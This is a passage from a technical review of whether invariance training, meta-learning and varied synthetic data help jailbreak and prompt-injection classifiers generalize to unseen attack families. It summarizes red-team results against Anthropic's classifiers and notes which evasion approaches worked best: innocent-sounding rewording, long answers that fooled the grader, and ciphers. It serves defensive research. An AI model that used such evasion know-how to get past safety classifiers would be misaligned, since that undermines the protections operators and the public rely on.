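The gradient ∇Rₑ measures how much a small change to w would alter the loss in family e, and it is zero if w is the best choice for that family. With the preamble, the best compromise is a confidence of 92.5%, slightly too low for family 1 and slightly too high for family 2, so both gradients are nonzero. As with REx, the penalty changes the outcome only if its weight λ is large enough.

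### DANN and CORAL

Domain-adversarial training, or DANN after the domain-adversarial neural network, takes a different approach. A second classifier tries to guess the family from the features φ(x), while φ learns to predict the harmful-or-harmless label and make that guess fail:

minimize label loss − λ · (loss of the family classifier)

If it works, prompts from every family have the same distribution of features. CORAL (short for correlation alignment) pursues the same goal without a second classifier. For each pair of families it penalizes differences between the averages μ and the covariances C of the features:

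minimize label loss + λ · Σ ( ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖² + ‖Cᵢ − Cⱼ‖² )

Neither method removes the preamble in the example. In both training families, half of all prompts have the preamble. It appears in 95% of attacks and 5% of harmless prompts in family 1, and in 90% of attacks and 10% of harmless prompts in family 2. The family classifier therefore can't use the preamble to tell the families apart, and the preamble's average is the same in both.

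CORAL might detect a difference between the families if φ keeps both features. If each feature is coded as +1 or −1 and their errors are independent, their covariance is 0.54 in family 1 and 0.48 in family 2. But dropping either feature would remove that difference, and the label loss is lower if φ drops content.

A variant called class-conditional DANN compares attacks only with attacks and harmless prompts only with harmless prompts. It could detect that 95% of attacks in one family have the preamble, compared with 90% in the other, but this signal is weak. A family classifier using it would correctly identify an attack's family only 52.5% of the time.

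Matching feature distributions can also make a classifier worse. If attacks make up half of one family's data and a tenth of another's, any feature that predicts the label will be distributed differently in the two, and DANN will penalize it. Krueger and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer methods that compare how features relate to the label in each domain. The problem is worst when a domain has only one label. To make an all-malicious dataset and an all-harmless one look identical, φ would have to discard everything that distinguishes attacks from harmless prompts. Anyone using DANN on attack families should therefore mix the same share of harmless prompts into each.

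### When the training families can't expose a shortcut

The example has one shortcut, whose relationship to the label differs between the two training families. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld et al.) studies cases with more shortcuts. It assumes that invariant features have the same relationship to the label in every domain, while the averages and spread of the shortcut features vary between domains. It also assumes unlimited data from each training domain, so any failure comes from the objective and not from sampling noise.

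When the observed data is a linear function of these features, IRM finds the best invariant classifier if there are more training domains than shortcut dimensions. Otherwise, its solution relies on shortcuts, and there is a classifier that uses only shortcuts and has a lower training loss than the best invariant one.

Adding a second shortcut to the example shows why. Suppose a prompt's layout predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in family 1 and 95% in family 2, while the preamble does so 95% of the time in family 1 and 90% in family 2, and the two features' errors are independent. A classifier flags a prompt if both features point to an attack, accepts it if neither does, and picks either answer with equal probability if they disagree.

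In family 1, both shortcuts are wrong for 0.5% of prompts and they disagree on 14%, so the error is 0.5% + 14%/2 = 7.5%. The error is also 7.5% in family 2, where the two shortcuts swap accuracies. The variance of the risks is zero, so REx with any β selects this classifier over the one that uses content. The classifier also satisfies IRM's condition, because a prompt that both shortcuts flag has a 99.4% chance of being an attack in either family. But in a new family where each shortcut is right 20% of the time, the error is 80%. A third training family would probably break the coincidence, as the theorem suggests.

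In this linear setting, twelve attack families could therefore expose at most eleven shortcut dimensions. Jailbreak collections differ in length, language, layout, period, topic and their writers' habits, and each of these could account for several dimensions. A dozen families seem unlikely to meet the condition.

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, for nonlinear data, some classifiers do almost perfectly on IRM's penalized objective and behave like the ideal invariant classifier on the training domains, yet make nearly the same predictions as ordinary training on domains far enough away. If the shortcuts are reversed in those domains, accuracy is close to zero. This is possible because the penalty depends only on behaviour where there is training data. The theorem rules out a guarantee for IRM, but it doesn't prove that IRM usually fails, because training may not find one of these classifiers.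 Similar results hold for several alternatives to IRM, including REx.

### The comparison on image datasets

Before 2020, many papers reported that invariance methods beat ordinary training on image datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that much of the difference came from how carefully each group tuned its models. They trained 45,900 neural networks to compare nine methods under equal conditions in their testbed, DomainBed.

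Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that ordinary training beat the best published results on four standard datasets by 0.8 to 2.0 percentage points. They attributed this mainly to a larger network, varied training images and careful tuning. When all nine methods had the same improvements, none beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any of the three rules for choosing settings. This is consistent with a later proof by Gouk and colleagues that no general-purpose method can do much better than ordinary training across all problems.

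The table shows average accuracy over all seven datasets, with settings chosen using validation data from the training domains. It also shows accuracy on the hardest domain of Colored MNIST, a synthetic dataset.

| Method | Average accuracy | Reversed Colored MNIST, settings chosen on training domains | Reversed Colored MNIST, settings chosen on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
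| Group DRO | 65.5% | 10.0% | 37.4% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 10.1% | 65.2% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 10.0% | 29.3% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 10.1% | 29.4% |

Colored MNIST closely resembles the preamble example. A classifier sorts handwritten digits into two groups. A digit's shape gives the right label 75% of the time in every domain. Its colour gives the right label 90% and 80% of the time in the two training domains, but 10% of the time in the reversed domain. With settings chosen on the training domains, all nine methods scored about 10% on the reversed domain, as a classifier using only colour would.

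Choosing settings on the test domain raised IRM to 65.2%, so it could learn to use shape. But someone without access to the test domain has no reason to choose those settings. In the preamble example, a classifier that uses the preamble gets 92.5% validation accuracy and one that uses content gets 80%, so a search over β would choose a value below 200. Holding out each training family in turn wouldn't help if the shortcut works in all of them. IRM still scored 10.0% on the reversed domain when its settings were chosen by cross-validation over whole domains.

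Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, try to remove misleading correlations from both the training and validation data. They first train a model to predict an image's domain from the image and its label, which makes the model represent whatever differs between domains, such as the link between colour and label. They then pair each image with one that has a similar representation but the opposite label, such as two red digits with different labels, so that colour no longer predicts the label in the paired data. Ordinary training on these pairs, with settings chosen on paired validation data, reached 69.7% accuracy on the reversed domain without using any test images.

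The same idea should apply to prompts. An attack with a long preamble would be paired with a harmless prompt that also has a long preamble, much like the harmless twins that Wu and Wei wrote for their wrappers. This requires harmless prompts that share the attacks' format. Each family in the preamble example has a few, but an all-malicious dataset with its own layout has none, so somebody would have to write them.

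DomainBed's 2020 results come from image networks that are small by current standards. Larger pretrained models were trained on far more kinds of data, so fewer inputs are unfamiliar to them. Li and colleagues distinguish diversity shift, where only the look of the data changes, from correlation shift, where familiar features have a different relationship to the label. They report evidence that large pretrained models cope better with diversity shift but do not handle correlation shift well. Invariance methods such as IRM and REx could therefore still help, since they were designed for correlation shift. Tests in 2026 on language model activations give some indication of how much they do.

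### A success on image attacks

*Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness* (Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues, 2022) treats attacks as domains, as one would treat jailbreak families. The attacks make small changes to an image so that a classifier mislabels it. The study measures whether the classifier still labels the image correctly, not whether it detects the attack.

The baseline trains on several attacks and minimizes the average loss. Ibrahim and colleagues train this baseline until its accuracy on the known attacks levels off, then add the REx variance penalty and continue training. Throughout, they regenerate the attacks against the current model. In the test, an image counts as correct only if the model labels it correctly under every attack in the set. This measure is demanding but sensible when an opponent can try each attack in turn.

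| Test, accuracy | Without REx | With REx |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), no attack | 99.0% | 90.0% |
| MNIST, all attacks seen in training | 63.2% | 63.4% |
| MNIST, all attacks, seen and unseen | 3.4% | 25.9% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR10), no attack | 80.0% | 76.8% |
| CIFAR10, all attacks, seen and unseen | 14.2% | 23.5% |

On CIFAR10, REx improved by 6.6 points on the best existing defence, which trained on a single strong attack and reached 16.9%. REx also raised accuracy on CIFAR10 against two unseen attacks of quite different kinds, from 24.5% to 63.5% against one that changes colours and from 4.0% to 31.8% against one that distorts shapes.

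This is good evidence that REx can help with attacks absent from training, but the gains were uneven. On MNIST, accuracy improved most on unseen attacks that were stronger settings of attacks in the training set, rising from 7.1% to 64.8% on one of them. On two other unseen attacks, accuracy fell by 18 and 10 points. When the baseline was trained on a different set of known attacks, REx raised overall MNIST accuracy only from 1.2% to 8.1%. These overall figures exclude one attack at a strength where no model exceeded about 5% accuracy.

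The nine-point loss on unattacked digits would be a serious problem in a safety classifier. If the equivalent mistakes were false alarms on harmless prompts, they would far exceed a 1% limit. An operator could raise the threshold to reduce them, but that might lose some or all of the gain in detection.

### Little effect on prompt classifiers

Fomin tried seven ways to reduce the performance gap between familiar and held-out datasets. The first six used activations from Llama-3.1-8B, and the last used Gemma-3-27B. Each figure is the change in average performance on held-out datasets.

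| Remedy | Change, percentage points |
|---|---|
| DANN, with the dataset as the domain | +0.4 |
| Deleting the 16 directions that best identify datasets | −1.75 |
| Giving small datasets more weight (1/size) | −1.0 |
| The same, more gently (1/√size) | −0.5 |
| Balancing attack categories | −0.8 |
| Balancing harmful and harmless prompts within datasets | 0.0 |
| Deleting 22 shortcut features (Gemma) | +0.7 |

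None of these remedies came close to closing the gap, which was at least 8 points of AUROC on both models.

Fomin tested only one of the five invariance methods in this section, DANN, so the results provide little evidence about IRM, REx or CORAL. The reweighting remedies resemble group DRO, but they base their weights on dataset size or attack category instead of the current loss. Fomin describes the tuning as reasonable but not exhaustive, and found no DANN settings that both improved average accuracy and stayed stable across training runs. DANN gained 13 points on BIPIA, a set of instructions planted in emails, code and tables, but lost 9 on the password-extraction dataset Mosscap.

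Deleting the dataset-identifying directions had even larger effects, raising detection by 21.4 points on LLMail's email injections and lowering it by 34.4 on InjecAgent's tool-based ones. Ten random deletions of the same size changed the average by only 0.02 points, so the chosen directions contained information the safety probe used. Fomin concludes that information about the dataset and information about harm partly overlap in the activations, which makes it hard to remove one without damaging the other.

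This explanation is plausible, but the benchmark creates some of the overlap, because 11 of its 17 datasets have only one label. Those datasets don't fully explain the gap, since Fomin also measured a gap of 12.5 points on the five datasets with a reasonable mix of both labels. But that comparison doesn't show whether DANN would do better if every dataset had a similar mix.

### A combination of IRM and DANN

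*SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) uses IRM and DANN together on a related problem, detecting unfaithful reasoning in language models. The reasoning a model writes out before it answers is unfaithful if it doesn't reflect how the model actually reached the answer. Like an activation probe, SIFT reads the model's internal states, but it follows how they change from layer to layer and step to step.

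Each training domain is a different change to the reasoning, such as paraphrasing or translation, that should not affect the verdict. Mohammad and colleagues compare SIFT with five other detectors on new subject areas, new models and a new language.

| Detector | AUROC, familiar data | New subject areas | New models | New language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIFT | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Simple probe on the final layer | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

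SIFT had the smallest generalization gap of the six detectors, dropping by at most 0.10, but it also had the lowest score on familiar data. On unfamiliar data it scored zero to three points higher than the simple probe, so its smaller gap mostly reflects a lower starting point.

Removing one component at a time gives a more direct estimate of what the invariance penalties contribute. After training on reasoning from four language models, SIFT had an AUROC of 0.65 on reasoning from new models. This fell to 0.61 without the IRM penalty, 0.62 without the DANN penalty, and 0.60 without the transformer, a part of the network unrelated to invariance. Training on one model instead of four lowered it to 0.58, so more variety in the training data helped more than either penalty.

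The penalties had a larger effect on consistency. SIFT changed its verdict on 10% of the altered traces, compared with 25% to 31% for the other detectors. That rate rose to 21% without IRM and 18% without DANN. But SIFT treats each kind of alteration as a training domain and is tested on many of the same kinds, so these results are weak evidence of consistency on kinds it has never seen. It also abstained on 51% of the traces, which probably removed many of the unstable cases.

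A much simpler technique, averaging four training runs of another detector, did almost as well as SIFT. It scored 0.71 on a measure that combines consistency, sensitivity and the share of traces judged, compared with 0.72 for SIFT. When both judged 70% of the traces, the difference between them was small enough to be due to chance.

Mohammad and colleagues conclude that over 80% of the detectors' instability comes from random variation between training runs rather than shifts in the data. But their results support that figure for only one of the six detectors, and random variation accounts for 27% to 30% in the other five. Averaging several runs is still an easy baseline that any invariance method should have to beat.

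### Why the tests disagree

The studies differ greatly in how much else changes with the domain. Ibrahim and colleagues apply every attack to the same kinds of images, with the same mix of labels, so almost nothing but the attack varies. Even a strong image model could identify which of nine attacks had altered an image only 45.1% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. Fomin's datasets differ in author, format, topic and labels, and a classifier could identify the source from the probe's activations 89.1% of the time. A method that compares domains can't easily separate the differences that matter from the ones that don't.

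Whether these methods help also depends on the kind of shift. REx assumes that new domains exaggerate the differences between known ones. A stronger version of a familiar attack fits this assumption well, which helps explain the large gains on MNIST. Among jailbreaks, the closest equivalent might be a role-play with a longer preamble or more layers of fiction. A new cipher does not fit, because the training data contains no information about how its symbols relate to harm. Krueger and colleagues note that IRM should not improve on ordinary training when only the inputs change and the right label for any given input stays the same. Piet and colleagues assumed that jailbreaks shift in this way.

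IRM may still help with some jailbreaks, because a classifier doesn't capture everything that determines the label. If it relies on the preamble and extracts little from the content, the relationship between its features and the label can change even though the label of each full prompt does not. IRM and REx are most likely to help with this kind of failure. If the classifier can't decode a cipher, it needs a better representation of the text, which no penalty on the training loss can supply.

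Finally, the studies measure success differently. DomainBed and Fomin report averages, while Ibrahim and colleagues count an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. REx gives up some accuracy in easy domains to improve accuracy in hard ones, so an average can hide its benefits. When Ibrahim and colleagues added REx on MNIST, mean accuracy over the unattacked images and the three training attacks fell from 82.1% to 78.3%. Selecting the model with the higher average accuracy on familiar data, as DomainBed's standard rule does, would have ruled out the REx model, even though it did far better on all the attacks together.

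A fairer test for jailbreaks would use many wrappers, put the same harmful requests and closely matched harmless ones inside each, and hold out whole families of wrappers. With each wrapper treated as a domain, every domain would contain both labels in equal shares, which removes the main obstacle to DANN. The test would also have far more domains than the usual dozen, so the domains would be more likely to outnumber the shortcuts, which helps IRM. The collection by Wu and Wei already has most of the structure this test needs. The comparison should include ordinary training on the same pairs, because the matched harmless requests already weaken many shortcuts and the invariance penalties might add little.

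## Does rehearsing on held-out families during training help?

Each round of episodic meta-training holds out some training families, updates the classifier on the others, and measures whether the update also helped on the held-out ones, somewhat like a leave-one-domain-out test. In image tests, the method has done about as well as ordinary training. In fake-speech detection, which is closer to jailbreak detection, it clearly helped only after researchers modified it. There appears to be no published test of the method on jailbreaks or prompt injections.

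### One round of training

*Learning to Generalize* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes the standard method, MLDG (meta-learning for domain generalization), which is designed to work with any classifier trained by gradient descent. Each round goes as follows, where Θ stands for the classifier's weights.

1. Split the training families at random into a practice group and a rehearsal group.
2. Compute the loss F(Θ) on the practice group and take a trial step of size α, which gives the weights Θ − α∇F(Θ).
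3. Compute the loss G on the rehearsal group using these trial weights.
4. Go back to Θ and change it in the direction that lowers both losses.

The full objective is

minimize F(Θ) + β · G(Θ − α∇F(Θ))

where β sets how much the rehearsal counts. The next round draws a new split. After training, the operator uses Θ as it is, so the method needs no examples of the new family.

For a short trial step, a first-order expansion gives

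G(Θ − α∇F(Θ)) ≈ G(Θ) − α ∇F(Θ) · ∇G(Θ)

The objective is therefore roughly F + βG − αβ ∇F · ∇G. The first two terms amount to ordinary training. The last term favors weights at which the two gradients point in similar directions, so a change that helps with the practice families also helps with the rehearsal families.

In this example, a classifier has two weights, one for the content feature and one for the preamble feature from the previous section. Role-play is the practice family and encoding is the rehearsal family. At two settings of the weights, A and B, the loss is 0.40 on each family. Each pair of numbers below lists content first and preamble second. The example uses α = 0.5 and β = 1.

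| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| ∇F (role-play) | (−0.2, −0.6) | (−0.6, −0.2) |
| ∇G (encoding) | (−0.2, 0.4) | (−0.4, 0.2) |
| Trial step | (+0.1, +0.3) | (+0.3, +0.1) |
| ∇F · ∇G | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| Encoding loss after the trial step | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| MLDG objective | 0.90 | 0.70 |

The total loss is 0.80 at both settings, so ordinary training favors neither. MLDG favors B because the quickest way to improve on role-play at A is to rely more on the preamble, which makes the classifier worse on encoded requests.

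Rehearsal works here only because the preamble misleads the classifier on encoded requests. If the preamble also helped on those requests, with ∇G equal to (−0.2, −0.4) at A, the trial step would lower the encoding loss to 0.26 and MLDG would prefer A. Rehearsal therefore can't detect a shortcut that works in every training family.

### Results on images

Li and colleagues tested MLDG on PACS, a set of 9,991 images in four styles: photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. Average accuracy was 67.2% with ordinary training and 70.0% with MLDG. Most of the gain came from the trial step, since accuracy was only 67.9% when they set α to zero, which removes that step but keeps the splits. Accuracy improved most on sketches, from 53.1% to 59.0%.

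The gain disappeared against a stronger baseline. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine methods, including MLDG, and chose settings using validation data from the training domains. MLDG scored 84.8% on PACS, compared with 85.7% for ordinary training. The score for ordinary training had risen by 18 points since 2017, which may have left fewer errors for MLDG to correct.

Averaged over all seven datasets, MLDG was 0.2 points behind ordinary training under that rule. It was 0.4 points ahead when settings were chosen by cross-validation over whole domains, and 0.2 ahead when they were chosen on the test domain. Under all three rules, it led on the DomainNet dataset, by 0.6 to 1.3 points, and trailed on PACS.

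Colored MNIST shows the weakness from the example. Even with settings chosen on the test domain, MLDG averaged 58.4% accuracy on this dataset, within 0.1 points of ordinary training, while IRM reached 70.2%. When the reversed domain is used for testing, colour predicts the label in both training domains, so a trial step that relies more on colour still does well on the training domain held out for rehearsal.

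### Results on fake speech

Detecting fake speech is much like detecting jailbreaks. The label is real or fake, each method of generating speech can serve as an attack family, and new methods keep appearing. Researchers in this field usually report the equal error rate (EER), which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes the detector misses equals the share of real recordings it wrongly flags.

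In *DGS-MLDG*, Qin, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 22 attack types from three datasets. On five unfamiliar test sets, MLDG lowered the mean EER from 16.2% to 15.8%. On two test sets from the same series as the training data, it raised the EER from 0.9% to 1.1% and from 8.6% to 9.7%. An operator who mostly sees familiar attacks would therefore get worse results with MLDG.

A later experiment separates the effect of rehearsal from that of extra data. In *Conflict-Aware Meta-Learning for Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection*, Qin, Lee and colleagues (2026) added a noisy copy of each of six attack types, making twelve domains. They trained two detectors and tested each on three datasets. The table averages the six results.

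| Training | Mean EER |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, original recordings | 7.0% |
| Ordinary, with noisy copies | 4.9% |
| MLDG, with noisy copies | 5.1% |
| MLDG with gradient surgery, with noisy copies | 3.6% |

MLDG beat ordinary training on the original recordings in five of the six comparisons. But when ordinary training used the same noisy copies as MLDG, it beat MLDG in five of six, so the extra data explains MLDG's apparent advantage.

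The last row adds a correction for conflicting gradients. In over 43% of training steps, the practice and rehearsal gradients pointed in opposing directions, as at setting A. When this happens, gradient surgery removes the part of the rehearsal gradient that directly opposes the practice gradient:

∇G becomes ∇G − (∇G · ∇F / ‖∇F‖²) ∇F

At setting A, this changes ∇G from (−0.2, 0.4) to (−0.3, 0.1), which weakens the evidence against the preamble, but the families swap roles in other rounds. Averaged over both roles, and ignoring the trial step, the combined gradients push the content weight up by 0.55 and the preamble weight up by 0.15, compared with 0.40 and 0.20 without surgery. The correction can therefore favour the feature on which the families agree. The version in the table replaces ∇F in this formula with a running average of past practice gradients, because the gradient from a single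 small batch is noisy.

Much of the improvement may not require rehearsal. Qin and colleagues also list an earlier system that applies a symmetric form of gradient surgery to ordinary training on augmented data. Its mean EER on the same six tests was 3.9%, about three quarters of the way from 4.9% to 3.6%. The two systems differ in other respects, so the comparison is rough, but researchers would need to rule out gradient surgery as a cause before crediting rehearsal with the whole gain.

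The results also vary between experiments. *Source-Directed Trajectory Perturbation at First-Order Cost for Domain Generalization* (Qin, Lee and Tu, 2026) reports an EER of 8.5% for MLDG on one test set. In the twelve-domain experiment above, MLDG had an EER of 5.8% on the same test set, with the same detector design and similar training settings. Qin, Lee and Tu used a single random seed for each method. Many of the reported differences between methods are smaller than this 2.7-point discrepancy.

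### Obstacles with jailbreak families

A dozen attack families may be too few for rehearsal to help. If one is kept for testing, rehearsing on three of the other eleven at a time allows 165 different splits, but the classifier still has only eleven families to learn from. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021), a survey, suggests that meta-learning does well when there are very many domains.

A rehearsal family is also never really unseen, because the classifier trains on it in other rounds. Once the classifier fits every training family almost perfectly, both gradients and their product are close to zero, so rehearsal has little effect. This could be a serious problem for jailbreak classifiers, which often score above 99% on familiar data.

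Rehearsal families may also be too similar to the practice families. In the conflict-aware study, detectors trained on one speech attack were often highly accurate on another from the same dataset, but accuracy across datasets fell as low as 40.4%. The researchers then trained detectors with MLDG, using three attacks for practice and three others for rehearsal. Accuracy on a separate evaluation set was 67.1% when the rehearsal attacks were similar to the practice attacks and 95.0% when they were very different.

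That gap overstates the value of dissimilar rehearsals. The dissimilar attacks came from the same corpus as the evaluation set, so the detector had trained on data more similar to the test data. A fair test would compare each result with ordinary training on the same six attacks. Still, the concern applies to jailbreaks, because training on one role-play family and rehearsing on another probably does little to prepare a classifier for a new cipher.

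Choosing very different families for each rehearsal could help, but the harmless data matters too. Qin, Lee and Tu reuse the same real recordings in every domain, so their rehearsals include new attacks but no new real speech. A safety classifier trained this way would not practice avoiding false alarms on unfamiliar harmless prompts. In *A Multi-directional Meta-Learning Framework for Class-Generalizable Anomaly Detection*, Roy, Mili and Boker (2026) vary both the normal traffic and the attacks when they train a network attack detector. Each round pairs several kinds of normal traffic with a few examples of other attack families. Their main comparison leaves out MLDG and ordinary pooled training, so it can't show how much the pairing contributes.

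MLDG also takes more compute than ordinary training. Each round requires two gradient computations instead of one, and the full method needs second derivatives because changing Θ changes the trial step. A common shortcut avoids the second derivatives by treating the trial step as fixed, but this drops part of the reward for agreement. Memory can also limit the batch size, which was 20 for ordinary training and 14 for the meta-learning methods in the twelve-domain speech experiment. These demands don't matter much for a linear probe, but for a fine-tuned language model, the extra compute could instead go to ordinary training on more data.

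### Rehearsing how to adapt

MLDG is based on MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which prepares a model to learn a new task from a few labelled examples. Applied to detection, MAML treats each attack family i as a task and splits its examples into a support set and a query set:

minimize Σᵢ queryᵢ(Θ − α∇supportᵢ(Θ))

Here supportᵢ and queryᵢ are the losses on the two sets. Both sets come from the same family, whereas MLDG takes its trial step on some families and scores it on others. MAML also scores the classifier only after it has adapted, so the objective doesn't require Θ to work well before adapting. The survey *Domain Generalization through Meta-Learning* (2024) notes that MAML assumes access to a few examples from the new domain, while MLDG doesn't.

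In *MetaAdvDet*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2019) used this approach to detect images that an attacker has subtly altered to fool a classifier. They built 20,000 small tasks, each containing real images and images altered by one type of attack. Each task's support set had one or five images per class, and its query set had 35 per class.

Training uses two copies of the same network. For each task, a working copy starts with the master network's weights and takes 12 gradient steps, called inner updates, on the support set. The working copy's loss on the query set then gives a gradient for the master. After 30 tasks, the outer update adjusts the master's weights using the sum of these gradients. The master learns weights that need only a few more steps to detect a particular attack.

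Ma and colleagues trained on nine attack types and tested on five others. At test time, every detector could be fine-tuned on the few examples of the new attack. The table gives F1 scores. For ordinary training, it shows the score of the better of two networks in each case.

| Images | Ordinary, 1 example per class | MetaAdvDet, 1 | Ordinary, 5 | MetaAdvDet, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.536 | 0.685 | 0.643 | 0.791 |
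| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.812 | 0.987 | 0.852 | 0.993 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.782 | 0.848 | 0.885 | 0.944 |

MetaAdvDet won every comparison in the table, but its one-example result on photographs is weaker than it looks. F1 here treats real images as the positive class, so if half the test images are real, a detector that labels every image real gets perfect recall and 50% precision, for an F1 of 0.667. MetaAdvDet scored only slightly higher, at 0.685, and a rival detector, NeuralFP, scored 0.698. With five examples, MetaAdvDet clearly beat all its rivals.

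An attacker who knew the detector's weights did much more damage. On photographs, MetaAdvDet scored between 0.548 and 0.633 against such attacks, even though it could adapt using one or five examples of them. The attacker targeted the master network and could not respond to the adapted version.

These results support rehearsing adaptation if an operator expects to collect a few labelled examples of each new attack. They provide no evidence about the first attack from a new family, because MetaAdvDet always had at least one example. *Learning Meta Model for Zero- and Few-shot Face Anti-spoofing* (2019) trains a detector of faked faces and tests the two cases separately, with no examples of a new kind of fake and with a few.

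### An experiment on jailbreak families

The closest work on jailbreaks is *Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025), which trains a defence to recognise "meta-operations", the basic manipulations behind known jailbreaks. This is not meta-learning, despite the name. After training on two or three of five jailbreak methods, the defence kept the success rate of four unseen methods below 10%. The benefit depended on which methods it trained on and was especially large for one pair. The paper suggests that some training methods share an underlying strategy with the unseen attacks. An experiment on rehearsal would therefore have to repeat the test with many choices of training families.

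The experiment could extend the leave-one-domain-out test of Hawkins and colleagues to a few dozen families. It would keep the earlier safeguards against leaked payloads and near-duplicates, and put matched harmful and harmless requests in every wrapper. In each training round, the rehearsal families should come from a different broad category than the practice families and use different payloads and sources of harmless requests. Detection rates on the held-out family at a 1% false positive rate would then show whether rehearsal helped.

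The baselines matter as much as the protocol. Ordinary training should get the same data and computation as MLDG. A version of MLDG with α = 0 would show whether the trial step helps. Another version should assign prompts to groups at random instead of by family. If it does as well as real MLDG, MLDG's gains do not come from rehearsing on unfamiliar strategies. Gradient surgery should be tried both with and without rehearsal, since the speech results leave its contribution unclear.

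A separate experiment could compare MAML-style and ordinary classifiers given zero, one, five or twenty labelled examples of the held-out family. The zero-example case would show whether training a classifier to adapt makes it worse at catching the first attack from a new family.

The number of families determines how small a difference the experiment can detect. Suppose the gap in detection rate between MLDG and ordinary training has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across families. The 95% confidence interval for the average gap is then at best about ±6 points with 12 families and ±3 with 48. Judging by the image and speech results, unmodified MLDG would probably score within a few points of ordinary training, a difference too small to detect with 12 families.

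## Does training on more varied attacks help?

Training on more varied attacks usually helps, but how much depends on which attacks a developer adds, and varied harmless prompts also matter a great deal. In the most ambitious published attempt, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, developers use language models to generate most of the training attacks instead of collecting them.

### How Anthropic generates its training data

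Sharma and colleagues start from a constitution, a set of written rules that sorts topics into harmful and harmless. Their chemical weapons constitution, for example, classes purifying restricted chemicals as harmful and explaining high-school chemistry as harmless. The training data comes from four sources.

1. Synthetic text: a language model trained to be helpful, but not to refuse, writes requests in every category and then writes answers to them. A prompted model filters out accidental refusals.
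2. Transformations: programs and language models rewrite this text without changing its meaning. They translate it, paraphrase it, vary the surrounding instructions or apply known jailbreak techniques, alone and in combination.
3. Automated red teaming: a model reads descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and invents new attacks, including long and multi-turn ones.
4. Existing collections of harmless prompts and answers, which help keep false alarms down.

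Transformations are an easy way to vary training attacks because each one works on every request. Twenty transformations give 380 ordered pairs, which also cover combined attacks, such as a role-play that contains an encoded request.

Automated red teaming played a smaller part. When the developers used it, its attacks and the harmless prompts added to balance them made up less than 2% of the training samples. Many of the early attacks got answers that had little to do with the harmful question, and training on them made the classifiers worse. Once filtered, the attacks helped an early prototype. The developers left them out of a later system because the harmless prompts added with them were too similar to the harmful categories. Adding variety can therefore make a classifier worse if it makes the labels less reliable.

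### Two systems and two tests

The best-known results come from two different systems.

| | Prototype | Later system |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers built from | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Topic | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Test | People paid to find universal jailbreaks | Held-out jailbreak attempts |
| Result | None found in over 3,000 hours | Over 95% refused, compared with 14% without classifiers |
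| Ordinary traffic | About 44% refused | 0.38 points more refused than without classifiers |

About 183 people attacked the prototype for rewards of up to $15,000. They had to get answers to ten harmful questions with one strategy. None of their 113 reports described a strategy that got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. The attackers could adapt to the system's responses, so this test was harder than one with a fixed set of prompts. But the prototype also refused 44% of ordinary traffic, which gave it a large advantage and made it unusable in deployment.

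In the most successful reports, attackers mainly reworded harmful requests to sound innocent or elicited very long answers that scored points with the automated grader. None of the successful attacks used well-known universal jailbreaks. This suggests that the classifiers handled familiar jailbreak wrappers well and that attackers did better without a recognisable one.

The later system's 0.38 points amount to 19 of the 5,000 conversations in the sample. False alarms were more common on questions close to the forbidden topic. The classifiers blocked a further 3.4% of real users' harmless chemistry questions that the model itself had not refused. They also flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

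### How new were the held-out attacks?

The held-out set contains 5,681 attempts built from jailbreak techniques and text transformations that the developers did not use to generate training data. Some are entirely new, and some were designed to get past classifiers. This set is a much harder test than a random split, but its attacks still have a lot in common with the training data.

The training and test sets both draw on published jailbreaks, translation and rewording, so a held-out technique may closely resemble one used in training. Sharma and colleagues withhold some details for security, which makes it hard to judge how similar the techniques are. All the attempts also target the same ten questions, so the test varies how requests are presented much more than their content.

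Ciphers are a special case because the developers trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication. Under its instructions, teaching the model a cipher counts as harmful whatever the message says. The classifier can therefore catch a new cipher without decoding it, as long as it detects that the user is introducing one. This policy lowers λ in the bound by Ben-David and colleagues by changing the labels, but it also blocks people who use ciphers harmlessly.

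The thresholds are a smaller concern. The developers chose them to catch the most attacks in their jailbreak dataset while keeping false alarms within set limits. If that dataset included the held-out attempts, the result is slightly optimistic, though two thresholds can't overfit thousands of prompts by much.

The 95% figure is good evidence that varied training helps against new variants and combinations of known techniques, but weaker evidence that it helps against strategies unlike any of them.

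### What changed when the data became more varied

In one experiment, Sharma and colleagues varied the number of transformations while using a quarter of the usual amount of training text. Detection at a fixed false positive rate generally rose as they added transformations. Since the amount of text apparently stayed the same, this is some of the best available evidence that variety helps independently of quantity. However, they varied the number of transformations rather than attack families. Translation into another language and a new jailbreak strategy each count as one transformation, although they probably differ in how much they help with an unfamiliar attack.

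More training data and larger classifiers also improved detection. Larger input classifiers had a smaller generalization gap, so a developer may be able to reduce the gap without finding new attacks.

Adding varied synthetic text from the harmless part of the constitution improved detection by over 40%, even though the training data already included a fixed pool of harmless prompts. The text covered harmless chemistry, everyday subjects, and harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, which this classifier was supposed to ignore. Removing any of the three made performance worse. Better harmless examples can raise detection because they lower the scores of harmless prompts, which lets the operator lower the threshold without causing more false alarms.

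### Familiar and unfamiliar shifts in the Gemini probes

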